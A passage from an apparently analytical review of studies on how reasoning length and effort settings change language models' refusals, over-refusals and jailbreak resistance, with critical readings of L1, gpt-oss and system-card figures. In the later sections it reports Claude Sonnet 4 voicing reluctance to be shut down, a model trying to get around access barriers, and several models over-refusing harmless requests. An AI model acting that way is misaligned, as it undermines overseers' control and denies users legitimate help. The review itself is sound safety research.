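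The evaluator must also ensure that other factors affecting refusals don't vary with the setting. They would vary if the evaluator sent low-setting requests through one provider and high-setting requests through another, or repeated only the failed prompts at a higher budget. Even when all the conditions hold, testing only two settings can't show whether the trend changes direction.

### What a study should log

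Most of these errors are easy to detect if the study keeps a record of every call:

- Setting: the exact value the evaluator sent, any value the gateway converted it to, and what kind of limit it was. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) uses "budget" for a minimum that it enforces by inserting "Wait", whereas Kraishan's budgets are ceilings and those of Marjanović and colleagues are targets.
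- Realised tokens: separate counts for the reasoning and the answer, with the median and the upper end of the range as well as the average, split by refusals and harmful answers. Retries belong in the total too. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) points out that a larger limit can use fewer tokens overall if it saves the evaluator from repeating calls that ran out of space.
- Truncations: the number of calls that reached a limit, and whether they stopped in the reasoning or in the answer. After a pilot, Kraishan reserved a fixed number of tokens for the answer on top of the thinking budget, because long reasoning would otherwise have cut off the answer.
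- Provider route: the gateway, the company that ran the model, the model version, the date and, where possible, the software that generated the text. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which changing only that software moved the success rate of jailbreaks by 8.9 points, with identical model weights.
- Empty answers: a count at every setting, separate from refusals. When Verma limited Qwen3-8B to 256 tokens in total with its thinking switched on, the model used all of them for reasoning and wrote no answers.

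How an evaluator treats empty answers can change a result substantially. Suppose a model gives 90 harmful answers to 450 requests and leaves 45 empty. The attack success rate is 20% if the evaluator counts the empty answers as safe and 22% if the evaluator drops them. If all 45 would have been harmful with more space, the rate is 30%. Reporting the number of empty answers lets readers calculate this range, and rerunning the 45 requests with a larger output cap would narrow it.

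## Models trained to reason to a requested length

Models often ignore a request for a certain number of reasoning tokens unless developers train them to follow it. This training may also change how they respond to harmful requests.

### A reward for hitting the length

Aggarwal and Welleck call their method length-controlled policy optimisation. They started from a model with 1.5 billion parameters that descends from R1 and had already had reinforcement learning on mathematics. To each practice problem they added "Think for n tokens.", drawing n at random between 100 and 4,000. The model attempted each problem several times, and each attempt earned the reward

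$$r = \mathbb{I}(y = y_{gold}) - \alpha\,|n_{gold} - n_y|$$

The first term is 1 if the answer *y* is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second is the length penalty, where *n*<sub>gold</sub> is the requested number of tokens, *n*<sub>y</sub> is the number the model generated, and α is 0.0003. Training then made attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

Suppose the requested length is 1,000 tokens and the model answers correctly after 1,500. It missed by 500 tokens, so its reward is 1 − 0.0003 × 500 = 0.85. A correct answer after 500 tokens gets the same reward, which discourages the model from stopping early on an easy problem. A wrong answer at exactly 1,000 tokens gets 0. A correct answer gets less than that only if it misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens, so correctness usually matters more than length.

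Aggarwal and Welleck named the resulting model L1-Exact. They then trained a second version, L1-Max, to treat the requested length as a maximum. Its reward is 0 for a wrong answer and 0.5 for a correct one, plus 0.0003 for each unused token or minus 0.0003 for each excess token, with the total kept between 0 and 1. If the requested length is 1,000 tokens, a correct answer earns 0.35 after 1,500 tokens and 0.59 after 700.

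On mathematics, L1-Exact's average length was within about 3% of the request, but outputs that were too long and too short offset each other in that average. The root-mean-square error, which counts both, was 18%. The average error was 21% on general reasoning questions outside the training set and 41% on general knowledge. Another 500 training steps reduced these to 11% and 24%. The largest errors came from requests for long traces on knowledge questions, where a long trace has little use. The same problem may occur with blunt harmful requests, since a model seldom needs 3,600 tokens to refuse one.

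L1 uses words associated with self-correction about twice as often at 4,096 tokens as at 512. The ratio of trace length to answer length stays roughly constant, so requesting fewer tokens tends to shorten the answer as well as the trace. In a safety test, a model asked for 512 tokens might therefore give less harmful detail simply because its answer is shorter.

To improve adherence, *BudgetThinker* inserts a marker at each eighth of the budget to show the model how much remains. Unlike "Wait", the marker doesn't suggest that the model's reasoning may be wrong. Adherence still depended on which budgets the developers used in training. After training at 6,000 tokens, the model finished 47% of its responses to mathematics problems within a budget of 2,000. After further stages at 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens, it finished 87%.

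A fixed token count also means the user has to guess how hard a problem is. *E1* instead trains a model to follow a relative effort setting. At maximum effort, the number of tokens varies with the difficulty of the problem.

### Adding safety to the reward

Balaji, Chen and colleagues (September 2025) adapted the L1 method to safety in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*. They found that L1-Exact was less safe than other models of its size and attributed this to its training on only mathematics and science. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies the same problem in models fine-tuned on 10,000 reasoning examples with no harmful content.

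To make L1 safer, Balaji and colleagues took prompts from the training set that Jiang and colleagues built for *SAFECHAIN*. They appended "Think for n tokens" to each, with n drawn at random between 0 and 4,000, and trained for 300 steps. The reward combined a safety score from Llama-Guard-3 with L1's length penalty. They trained a larger L1 model, with 8 billion parameters, the same way.

They then tested both models on 60 jailbreak prompts from StrongREJECT, requesting 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. The share of safe responses rose with the requested length. It was low at 512 tokens, at 40% in the only case where they report the score. L1's accuracy also rose with length, roughly linearly on graduate-level science questions and law-school admission questions, but on competition mathematics it levelled off after about 2,048 tokens.

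The safety result is weaker evidence than the consistent rise suggests. With 60 prompts and one answer to each, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Balaji and colleagues also don't report how many tokens the models used. Their running times appear to come from the requested lengths, because 2,048 tokens at their measured speed of 107.33 tokens per second gives exactly the 19.08 seconds they report. L1 missed its targets by 21% to 41% on unfamiliar tasks. The length penalty probably improved adherence to the requested lengths on harmful prompts, but without token counts nobody can tell by how much.

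Llama-Guard-3 both supplied the training reward and graded the test. If it mistakes some kinds of harmful answer for safe ones, training will reward the model for producing those answers, and the test will count them as an improvement. A different grader could detect this. Balaji and colleagues also don't report an over-refusal rate, so the model might have become safer on these prompts by refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

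The length penalty may have affected refusals too. Balaji and colleagues don't give the formula for their combined reward. If they only replaced "correct" with "safe" in L1's reward, a 50-token refusal would earn 0.86 when the prompt asks for 512 tokens. When the prompt asks for 3,600, it would earn −0.065, slightly less than an unsafe response of exactly the right length. To earn the full reward, the model would have to write a safe 3,600-token output, so it would learn to produce long, safe outputs that the original model might never have produced.

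### Faster models with more time to reason

Balaji and colleagues also tested quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and often to make the model faster. They reduced the weights from 16 bits to 8 and to 4. At 512 tokens, the reduction to 4 bits lowered the share of safe responses from 40% to 10%, a difference of 18 prompts out of 60 that chance can't easily explain. The 8-bit versions lost 3% to 7%. If these are percentage points, the loss is two to four prompts, which could be chance.

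Balaji and colleagues' safety results for the smaller model don't support their conclusion that a faster model can compensate for lower precision by writing more reasoning in the same time. The 8-bit version at 2,048 tokens took 19.08 seconds, 28% longer than the 14.91 seconds the full-precision version took at 1,024 tokens, and scored 1.4% lower. The 1.4% is puzzling, because one prompt out of 60 is worth 1.7 points. On competition mathematics at 2,048 tokens, the smaller model's accuracy was 12.66% at full precision and 10.92% at 8 bits.

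The case for quantisation is stronger with the larger model. With both versions at 2,048 tokens, the 8-bit one scored 2% lower. According to the paper, it also took 16.4% less time, but the speeds listed there imply a saving of about 31%.

### How much reasoning a guard model needs

Developers use guard models to classify users' messages to a chatbot, and the chatbot's replies, as harmful or harmless. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, NVIDIA, May 2025) tested how much reasoning a guard model needs.

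The researchers first gave DeepSeek-R1 the correct label for each example in a training set and had it explain why the example was harmful or harmless. These explanations averaged 15 sentences, or about 300 tokens. R1 then shortened them to budgets of 1 to 10 sentences, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each version. The one-sentence traces averaged about 15 tokens.

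They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged items that are really harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a test contains 100 harmful items and the guard flags 90 items, of which 72 are harmful. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 72%, and its F1 score is about 0.76. A guard that flagged everything would have perfect recall but would lose precision, so F1 falls when a guard wrongly flags harmless content as well as when it misses harmful content.

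The table also includes a dual-mode guard. Half of its training examples had reasoning traces, and a marker in the prompt switches its reasoning on or off. The researchers repeated the main experiments with the smaller Gemma-3-4B. Custom policies are rules that differ from those in training, such as a ban on tax advice or permission to use slurs in a game.

| Guard model | Llama, standard tests | Llama, custom policies | Gemma, standard tests | Gemma, custom policies |
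|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.832 | 0.845 | 0.807 | 0.831 |
| One-sentence traces | 0.841 | 0.854 | 0.832 | 0.840 |
| Full traces | 0.841 | 0.878 | 0.830 | 0.834 |
| Dual-mode, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.816 | 0.831 |
| Dual-mode, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.868 | 0.830 | 0.835 |

On the standard tests, both models did as well with one sentence of reasoning as with a full trace. One-sentence traces made the Llama guard take 35% longer than the version without reasoning, while full traces made it take 171% longer.

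On custom policies, Llama had an F1 score of 0.878 with full traces and 0.854 with one-sentence traces. The whole gain came from CoSA, one of the two custom tests, whose rules can directly contradict those in training. This fits the view of Zaremba and colleagues that more compute helps a model apply a policy it knows to unfamiliar cases. The evidence from Gemma is mixed. Sreedhar and colleagues describe a small drop on custom policies with one-sentence traces, but Gemma's score dropped only on CoSA, and its average over both tests was slightly higher with one sentence.

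Later studies also suggest that guard models often need little reasoning. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that adding a reasoning trace did not improve accuracy when the underlying model stayed the same, and sometimes lowered it. The paper suggests that current tests may be too easy for reasoning to help. *AdaGuard* (2026) trains a guard to decide when to reason. This guard matched the F1 score of one that always reasons, while reasoning on about a third of cases.

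A guard model only has to classify a request, which is easier than answering it safely because a chatbot must also decide what to do about any harm it recognises. These results therefore don't show that a chatbot needs only one sentence of reasoning. They do fit the finding of Mao and colleagues that models often recognised a harmful request early in the trace and complied anyway.

### Effects of training and effects of length

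Training on reasoning traces can improve a guard model even when it doesn't reason at test time. With reasoning off, the Llama version of the dual-mode guard scored 0.847 on the standard tests, compared with 0.832 for the guard trained without traces. Turning reasoning on didn't raise the score further. Training accounted for a smaller part of the gain in the Gemma version, which scored 0.816 with reasoning off and 0.830 with it on, compared with 0.807 for the guard trained without traces.

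A related limitation of the sentence-budget experiment is that each budget produced a different fine-tuned model, so the scores compare models trained on different traces. The one-sentence traces were also summaries of R1's longer reasoning, written with access to the correct label. The guard may therefore need only one sentence because R1 had already done the longer reasoning before training.

For L1 and the models of Balaji and colleagues, a single trained model covers every requested length, which makes the comparison between lengths cleaner. But its safety curve may still differ from that of the original model. *Budget Internalization* found large differences in mathematics accuracy after training Qwen3.5-4B with a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens per attempt and no length stated in the prompt. At that limit, the trained model's accuracy was 34.8 points above the original's. At a limit of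 64,000 tokens, it was 30.2 points below, because the original kept improving with more reasoning and the trained model barely used the extra space. On average, the trained model wrote about 5,000 tokens, while the original wrote about 27,000.

An evaluator who tested only the trained model would conclude that reasoning beyond a few thousand tokens has little value, which is false for the original model. Training could change a safety curve in the same way. Balaji and colleagues trained their models on requested lengths of up to 4,000 tokens, so their rising curve is weak evidence about results at the 16,000-token budgets that Wu and colleagues tested.

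Comparing models at successive stages of training would help separate the two effects. L1-Exact learned to follow a requested length without any reward for safety, while the later models were also rewarded for safety. If L1-Exact becomes safer when asked to reason for longer, the extra reasoning probably helps by itself. If only the safety-trained models do, they probably learned this pattern from the safety reward. Balaji and colleagues tested both kinds of model but describe safety rising with length only for the safety-trained ones. With 60 prompts, a moderate rise in L1-Exact would be hard to tell from noise, so the comparison needs several hundred harmful prompts, along with harmless ones to measure over-refusal.

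## The gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort

OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with about 117 and 21 billion parameters, in August 2025. It trained them to follow one of three effort levels (low, medium or high), whereas Aggarwal and Welleck trained L1 to follow a requested number of tokens. Researchers can read the gpt-oss models' full traces, so they can examine how the effort level affects the reasoning as well as the answer. Raising the level makes the models much safer on some harmful prompts but hardly affects their answers to others.

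### A keyword in the system prompt

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), developers set the effort level by putting a short phrase, such as "Reasoning: low", in the system prompt, which precedes the conversation. A higher level lengthens the average trace, but the length still depends heavily on the task. gpt-oss-20b averaged more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per problem on competition mathematics, while its high-effort traces in the safety experiment described below averaged 3,884 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens.

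Whoever runs the model chooses the effort level. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can pick the least safe level or remove the refusals by fine-tuning. The effort level matters more when the attacker doesn't control it, for example when a company's assistant reads a document that the attacker wrote.

OpenAI published capability scores at all three effort levels. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, gpt-oss-120b without tools scored 56.3% at low effort, 80.4% at medium and 95.8% at high. Its gain was smaller on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where it scored 85.9% at low effort and 90.0% at high.

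For refusals, jailbreaks and conflicting instructions, OpenAI reports one score per model in each test category and doesn't state the effort level. The closest results to a safety measurement at different effort levels come from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI uses to measure both performance and safety. The larger model's score rose from 53.0% at low effort to 57.6% at high effort. On a subset of criteria that several physicians agreed on, the smaller model's score fell from 84.9% to 82.6% over the same range. HealthBench measures the quality of health advice, so these results don't show whether either model refuses harmful requests more often at higher effort.

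### Harm that the model has to infer

In *Is Reasoning Capability Enough for Safety in Long-Context Language Models?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) varied the effort level on prompts that never state their harmful aim. The model has to infer the aim from information in a text of up to 64,000 tokens. They based the prompts on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and wrote three versions of each that require different kinds of inference. For comparison, they tested prompts in which the text states the harmful request outright.

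A language model graded each answer from 1 to 5, where 5 means the answer fully carries out the harmful request. The researchers counted only a 5 as unsafe. The table gives the share of answers that scored 4 or less.

| Model | Length of text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | No surrounding text | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |
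| gpt-oss-20b | 16,000 tokens | 7% | 60% | 76% |

None of the three curves changes direction. The step from 91% to 92% could easily be chance, but the other steps are too large for that. Each figure for the larger model averages 300 answers, three for each request. Even if the three answers to each request counted as only one, the margin of error for the rise from 40% to 63% would be about 13 points.

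The smaller model's score also varied for reasons other than effort. At 16,000 tokens and medium effort, its safe share was 67% in the main experiment and 60% in the table. This seven-point gap is large compared with some of the effects in earlier sections, but small compared with the 69-point rise from low to high effort.

### Which model the overall averages describe

Fu and colleagues also report overall safe shares of 27.0% at low effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high, but they don't name the model. These figures can't all be averages for gpt-oss-120b over the three text lengths in the main experiment. At low effort, its safe share was 72% with no surrounding text and 12% at 64,000 tokens, so an average of 27.0% would require a share of −3% at 16,000 tokens.

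Adding a fourth length removes the contradiction. In a separate test at medium effort, gpt-oss-120b had a safe share of 68.7% with texts of 4,000 tokens. Combining this with its medium-effort results at the other three lengths gives

$$\frac{91.3+68.7+58.3+40.0}{4} \approx 64.6$$

which matches the reported average. The same calculation for gpt-oss-20b gives 69.6%. The averages therefore probably describe gpt-oss-120b over four text lengths, although this calculation confirms only the medium figure.

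If that is right, the model's low-effort safe shares at 4,000 and 16,000 tokens must add up to about 24 percentage points. The share at 4,000 tokens could then be no higher than about 24%, down from 72% with no surrounding text. A few pages of text would be enough to cause most of the fall at low effort.

### The return on longer reasoning

The averages rise by 37.6 points from low to medium effort and by 15.8 points from medium to high, although the second step more than doubles the length of the reasoning. Fu and colleagues call this a trade-off between safety and efficiency.

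For gpt-oss-20b, how quickly the safety gains from longer reasoning diminish depends on how one measures length. Its traces averaged 311 characters at low effort, 1,949 at medium and 3,884 at high. Each extra 1,000 characters added about 32 points to the safe share between low and medium effort, and about 8 between medium and high. But the traces became more than six times as long in the first step and only doubled in the second, so the gain per doubling was much steadier, at about 20 points and then 16. OpenAI found a similar pattern on most ordinary tasks, where the models' accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of length. Because users pay by the token, they still get a much smaller safety gain for their money from the second step.

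The gain from more effort also depends on how many unsafe answers remain. With no surrounding text, gpt-oss-120b gained 19 points from low to medium effort and only one more from medium to high. With 64,000 tokens of surrounding text, it gained 28 points and then another 23.

At an estimated four characters per token, gpt-oss-20b's traces ran from roughly 80 tokens at low effort to just under 1,000 at high effort. Most of its improvement came before 500 tokens. Most of the range of budgets Wu and colleagues tested is above the lengths at which gpt-oss-20b improved here. They also used plainly harmful requests and different models.

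### Missing the harm and answering with a warning

To find out why gpt-oss-20b gave unsafe answers, Fu and colleagues sorted its failures at 16,000 tokens using categories from Mao and colleagues. In one category, the model puts the information together without identifying the result as harmful. In the other, it identifies the harm but answers anyway, with a warning. The percentages are shares of 900 answers at each level.

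| Effort | Average trace | Safe | Did not identify the harm | Answered with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low effort, the model fully answered 93% of the prompts after reasoning for about 80 tokens. It needed very little reasoning to produce the harmful answer and much more to refuse. In one of o1's arithmetic tests, by contrast, the attack at first needed extra compute to succeed.

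Fu and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning helps largely by making the model more likely to recognise the harm. The results from low to medium effort support this conclusion, since failures to identify the harm fell by 51 points and answers with a warning fell by less than three. From medium to high effort, however, the declines were similar, at 8.7 points for failures to identify the harm and 7.7 for answers with a warning.

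With more effort, the model apparently became better at acting on the harm it had noticed as well as at noticing it, although the small drop in answers with a warning doesn't show this. At low effort, 27.3% of answers avoided the first kind of failure, and about a quarter of those were safe. At medium effort, 78.3% avoided it, and about three-quarters of those were safe. At high effort, 87% of the answers that avoided it were safe. This calculation assumes that the model recognised the harm whenever its answer was safe, but some answers may have been safe only because they were too incomplete to score a 5.

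In one of the paper's examples, gpt-oss-20b's low-effort trace plans the answer without mentioning a safety policy. At medium effort, the model considers the policy, decides that an educational framing makes the answer acceptable, and complies with cautions. At high effort, it repeatedly reconsiders the same policy and refuses. OpenAI taught these models to refuse through deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before answering. A very short trace may end before the model has considered those rules.

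Ri and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b tends to reach its decision early in its reasoning trace. This does not conflict with these gains, because a fifth of the average high-effort trace is longer than a whole low-effort trace.

### Room for improvement

The simplest explanation for the large gains is that the models had many unsafe answers to eliminate. When the text stated the harmful request outright, at least 98% of each model's answers were safe at every text length in the main experiment. That experiment used the default settings, and its results on inferred harm match the medium-effort figures, so high effort could have added at most two points. OpenAI's standard test of disallowed requests also leaves little room for improvement, with gpt-oss-120b scoring at least 96.7% in every category.

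Room for improvement also affects the comparison between short and long texts. Fu and colleagues say that extra reasoning helps most with long ones, which is true in percentage points. Between low and high effort, gpt-oss-120b gained 51 points at 64,000 tokens and 20 with no surrounding text. But high effort eliminated a larger share of the unsafe answers when there was no surrounding text (71%) than at 64,000 tokens (58%).

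More effort doesn't always help when the starting score is low, though. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) found that two attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time at low, medium and high effort. The models had plenty of room to improve and didn't, so something about Fu and colleagues' prompts must make extra reasoning useful.

### The need to infer intent

Those prompts differ in that the model must work out what it is being asked to do before it can judge whether to refuse. More reasoning gives it more chances to make that judgement. An attack that interferes with the reasoning removes this advantage, because the model may spend the extra tokens following the attacker's lead.

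Fu and colleagues tested whether the models simply had trouble putting the information together. They wrote harmless prompts with the same structure and asked the models to infer each prompt's aim. In the three versions that required inference, both gpt-oss models succeeded at least 95% of the time. They could evidently work out what a text described, even at lengths where less than 50% of their responses to harmful prompts were safe.

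The gains from effort were also larger for the versions that required more complex inference, and those versions were the least safe at low effort. Fu and colleagues suggest that inference and safety judgement compete for space in a short trace, which would explain both results. But they acknowledge that their versions differ in more than the depth of reasoning required, so the comparison can't establish this explanation.

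Another result suggests that a reminder to check for harm may help the model more than a long reasoning trace does. When the researchers added a system prompt telling the models to consider the potential harm of the combined information, gpt-oss-20b's share of safe responses rose from 68% to 97%, averaged over all three versions and text lengths. The share for GPT-4.1, which writes no reasoning trace before it answers, rose from 20% to 76%. Higher reasoning effort may work partly by making the model more likely to check for harm unprompted.

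The reminder raised gpt-oss-20b's over-refusal rate on harmless but sensitive questions from 4.7% to 11.7%. GPT-4.1's rate fell slightly, from 3.3% to 1.7%.

### The strict definition of unsafe

Counting only a score of 5 as unsafe could exaggerate the safety gains from higher effort. Under the grading rubric, an answer that contains explicitly prohibited content but doesn't directly fulfil the request scores 4. The medium-effort answer in the example above scored 4, so it counted as safe even though the model had not refused.

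Suppose that at low effort 60 of 100 answers score 5 and 10 score 4, while at high effort 40 score 5 and 30 score 4. Because only a score of 5 counts as unsafe, the safe share rises from 40% to 60%, yet the number of answers with prohibited content stays at 70. The same rule could also hide an effect on plainly stated requests. If a model's answers to these requests moved from 4 to 1 as effort rose, its safe share would stay at 100%.

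The definition probably doesn't explain most of the gain for gpt-oss-20b. Between 10% and 20% of its answers included a warning and still scored 5, so a warning did not reliably make an answer count as safe. Failures to identify harm also fell sharply, which a change in wording would not easily produce. Three automated graders gave identical scores to more than 96% of the answers in a sample, but they presumably shared the rubric, so their agreement is not evidence that 5 is the right threshold. The full distribution of scores at each effort level would show how much of the gain consists of refusals.

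The need to infer intent is the best of the three explanations for the results. The gains required room for improvement, and the strict threshold may have enlarged them somewhat, but neither explains why the model so often failed to identify the harm at low effort.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

Fu and colleagues did not vary effort on the prompts that stated the harmful request outright. The models' scores on these prompts were near-perfect at the default setting, so they had little room to improve at high effort, but they might still be less safe at low effort. Testing the models on the stated and inferred versions of the same 100 requests at all three levels would show how much the effect of effort depends on how plainly the text states the harm.

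The existing prompts allow a smaller version of this test. A separate language model labeled 54% of them as containing at least one piece of information that hints at harm by itself. If extra reasoning helps by revealing a hidden aim, its effect should be larger on the other 46%.

The sweep also can't separate the effect of reasoning length from the keyword's other effects. Fu and colleagues caution that effort may change how much the model corrects itself, how it phrases refusals and how readily it applies its safety policy. They therefore treat the effort level as a diagnostic tool and don't recommend it as a defence. An evaluator could cut high-effort traces at 311 characters and compare the answers with those from complete low-effort traces. More refusals from the cut traces would suggest that the keyword changes what the model reasons about from the start. The evaluator would first have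 to rule out the abrupt ending as the cause.

The effort levels also need to be tested on harmless prompts that require the same kind of inference. Fu and colleagues measured over-refusal with and without the safety reminder, but not at different effort levels, so part of the rise in gpt-oss-20b's share of safe responses could come from a growing tendency to refuse any long text on a sensitive subject.

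## Commercial models across effort settings

Developers run most of the large safety tests on commercial models and publish the results in system cards, the long documents that accompany a new model. Recent cards from Anthropic and OpenAI rarely include the effort level used for a refusal score, so they can't replace a sweep across effort levels like the one Fu and colleagues ran on gpt-oss. Two other experiments varied how much commercial models reason, but neither measured refusal. In one, models were asked whether they would accept being shut down, and in the other, they were asked what they would rescue first.

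### The setting behind each score

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives two scores for each test of single requests, one with extended thinking off and one with it on. With extended thinking on, the model writes a reasoning trace. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 presents this switch and the effort level as separate controls. Opus 4.6 has four effort levels, so the two controls give eight combinations. Anthropic reports refusals for two of them and doesn't name the effort level. If it used the default, both scores are for high effort.

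By June 2026 Anthropic had merged its scores for thinking on and thinking off. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gives Sonnet and Opus models one combined score, and gives Mythos and Fable models, which always think, a score with thinking on. This can distort comparisons. Sonnet 5 responded harmlessly to 96.65% of harmful requests and Fable 5 to 96.94%, but only Sonnet 5's figure includes answers without thinking. Thinking had raised the score of an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, by 1.16 points. If it does the same for Sonnet 5, that model's score with thinking on is about 97.2%, which is above Fable 5's.

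OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of harmful requests, over-refusal and jailbreaks without naming an effort level, although the model accepts five effort levels, according to OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI gives more detail about effort for some other tests. At maximum effort, Astra tried to get around a warning or access barrier in 19% of attempts, compared with 64% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra's advantage on factual errors was especially large at very low reasoning settings, so it evidently measured those errors at more than one setting.

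| Model | Date of card | Thinking during the refusal tests | Effort level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Off and on, separate scores | Not named |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | Off and on, one combined score | Not named |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | On, the only option | Not named |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Not named | Not named |

### Little room near 100%

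The Opus 4.6 card has the most useful figures because it reports results with thinking off and thinking on separately for four models. Anthropic used a standard set of 6,000 handwritten prompts, run in seven languages, and a harder set of 140,000 machine-written prompts in English. Half of the harder prompts are harmful requests that hide their intent, and the other half are harmless questions, many with an elaborate justification. Each cell gives the percentage with thinking off, then with thinking on.

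| Model | Safe answers, standard | Safe answers, harder | Over-refusals, standard | Over-refusals, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.53 → 99.74 | 99.11 → 99.25 | 0.80 → 0.56 | 0.06 → 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.57 → 99.82 | 99.13 → 99.42 | 0.74 → 0.93 | 0.95 → 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.37 → 98.53 | 98.44 → 98.35 | 0.10 → 0.07 | 11.69 → 5.32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.45 → 98.95 | 99.05 → 98.19 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 7.15 → 4.87 |

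On the standard harmful requests, thinking reduced Opus 4.6's rate of unsafe answers from 0.47% to 0.26%. That is a 45% reduction, though the change is hard to see on a graph that runs from 0 to 100%. Thinking reduced the other three models' unsafe answers by between 32% and 58%.

Only a very large test can detect a change this small. An evaluator with 450 harmful requests would expect about two unsafe answers from Opus 4.6 with thinking off and one with it on. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between safe-answer rates of 99.53% and 99.74%, the evaluator would need about 13,000 independent requests at each setting. Testing five effort levels would take 65,000 requests, and the differences between neighbouring levels would probably be even smaller.

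Anthropic wrote the harder set because scores on the standard one were nearly perfect, or "saturated". But with thinking off, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did better on the new harmful requests than on the standard ones. The new harmless questions were harder for both models, and thinking changed those results much more. It cut Sonnet 4.5's over-refusal rate by more than half without clearly changing its answers to harmful requests. Anthropic explains that Sonnet 4.5 tends to treat a long backstory as an attempt to fake a legitimate purpose. In one example, it refused to list symptoms of chemical exposure for a medical student who had described the assignment in detail. Thinking may help the model focus on the question rather than the backstory, but Anthropic doesn't test this explanation.

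On the same harder set, thinking nearly doubled Haiku 4.5's rate of unsafe answers, from 0.95% to 1.81%, but reduced over-refusals. Haiku apparently became more willing to answer everything, as Ri and colleagues found in three of their four open models. The standard set alone would have suggested that thinking makes Haiku safer.

A sweep across effort levels would have more room to show improvement on tests that Anthropic already runs. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model answered 94.67% of harmful requests safely through the API without a system prompt, and 99.53% on claude.ai, which has one. This gap of nearly five points is larger than any effect of thinking on harmful requests in the table above, so an evaluator must use the same system prompt at every effort level. Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately from start to finish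 in only 60% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. Extra effort could raise that score by up to 40 points, but the margin of error is 14 points, so a sweep would need many more conversations.

OpenAI avoids the ceiling by building its tests from real conversations that its existing models handled badly. Selecting prompts this way can bias a comparison across effort levels. Suppose a model fails on a random 10% of prompts at every effort level, and the evaluator keeps the 100 prompts out of 1,000 that it failed at low effort. At high effort it will fail about 10 of those 100, which looks like a huge improvement. Rerunning low effort on the same 100 prompts would also produce about 10 failures, showing that the extra effort made no difference.

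### Claude Sonnet 4 on being switched off

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Benton, Perez and aryopg, 2025) collects tasks on which models do worse as they reason longer. In one, the model is told that a person has an apple and an orange, given an irrelevant 61% probability about the fruits' varieties, and asked how many fruits the person has. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 answered less accurately with more reasoning because they kept returning to the irrelevant details in their reasoning traces.

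The researchers also asked models about their own survival. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% as it reasoned more. Without reasoning, the model tended to dismiss the question and say it had no sense of self-preservation, but with a large reasoning budget it often wrote about a deep reluctance to lose the ability to interact and help.

These answers record what the model writes about shutdown, not what it would do if someone tried to shut it down. They also involve no harmful request, so they can't show whether longer reasoning weakens refusals. But they show that more reasoning can change a safety-related answer from a stock denial to something quite different, which a test with short traces would have missed.

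A 13-point fall would exceed chance if each setting had about 110 independent answers. However, Benton and colleagues concentrated on the survival questions because they showed clear trends, while most models' answers to the safety questions were stable. The clearest of several trends is probably partly due to luck, so the true decline may be smaller. The two percentages also don't show whether the decline was steady. Benton and colleagues recommend testing safety across the full range of reasoning lengths. People from Anthropic's fellowship programme co-wrote the underlying paper, but the refusal scores in Anthropic's 2026 cards don't cover the full range.

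### Rescuing the dog or the e-book reader

In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models at more effort settings. Each prompt in their test, ProtectionBench, describes an everyday event that threatens an object much more than the person or animal beside it. In one, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in. The model must choose which to deal with first, leaving the other in the water for another minute.

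The 285 prompts are grouped into 34 families. Prompts in a family share one event but vary details such as the breed of dog or the age of the person. Every model answered each prompt four times at each setting, for 1,140 answers per model at each setting. The main score is the greater-consequence choice rate, the share of answers that deal first with whatever faces the greater physical damage, which in these prompts is always the object. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the object in 1,110 answers at high effort, a score of 97.37%.

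A high score doesn't mean that a model is safe. Four human raters chose the object every time, but Li and colleagues don't claim that this is the morally correct choice. A low score means that a model often puts people and animals first even when they are in little danger. The closest parallel in refusal testing, if there is one, is over-refusal, where a model follows a cautious rule even though the facts show that the case is harmless.

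| Model | Settings, least effort first | Score at each setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | 68.77%, 93.51%, 96.32%, 97.37%, 96.84%, 97.46% |
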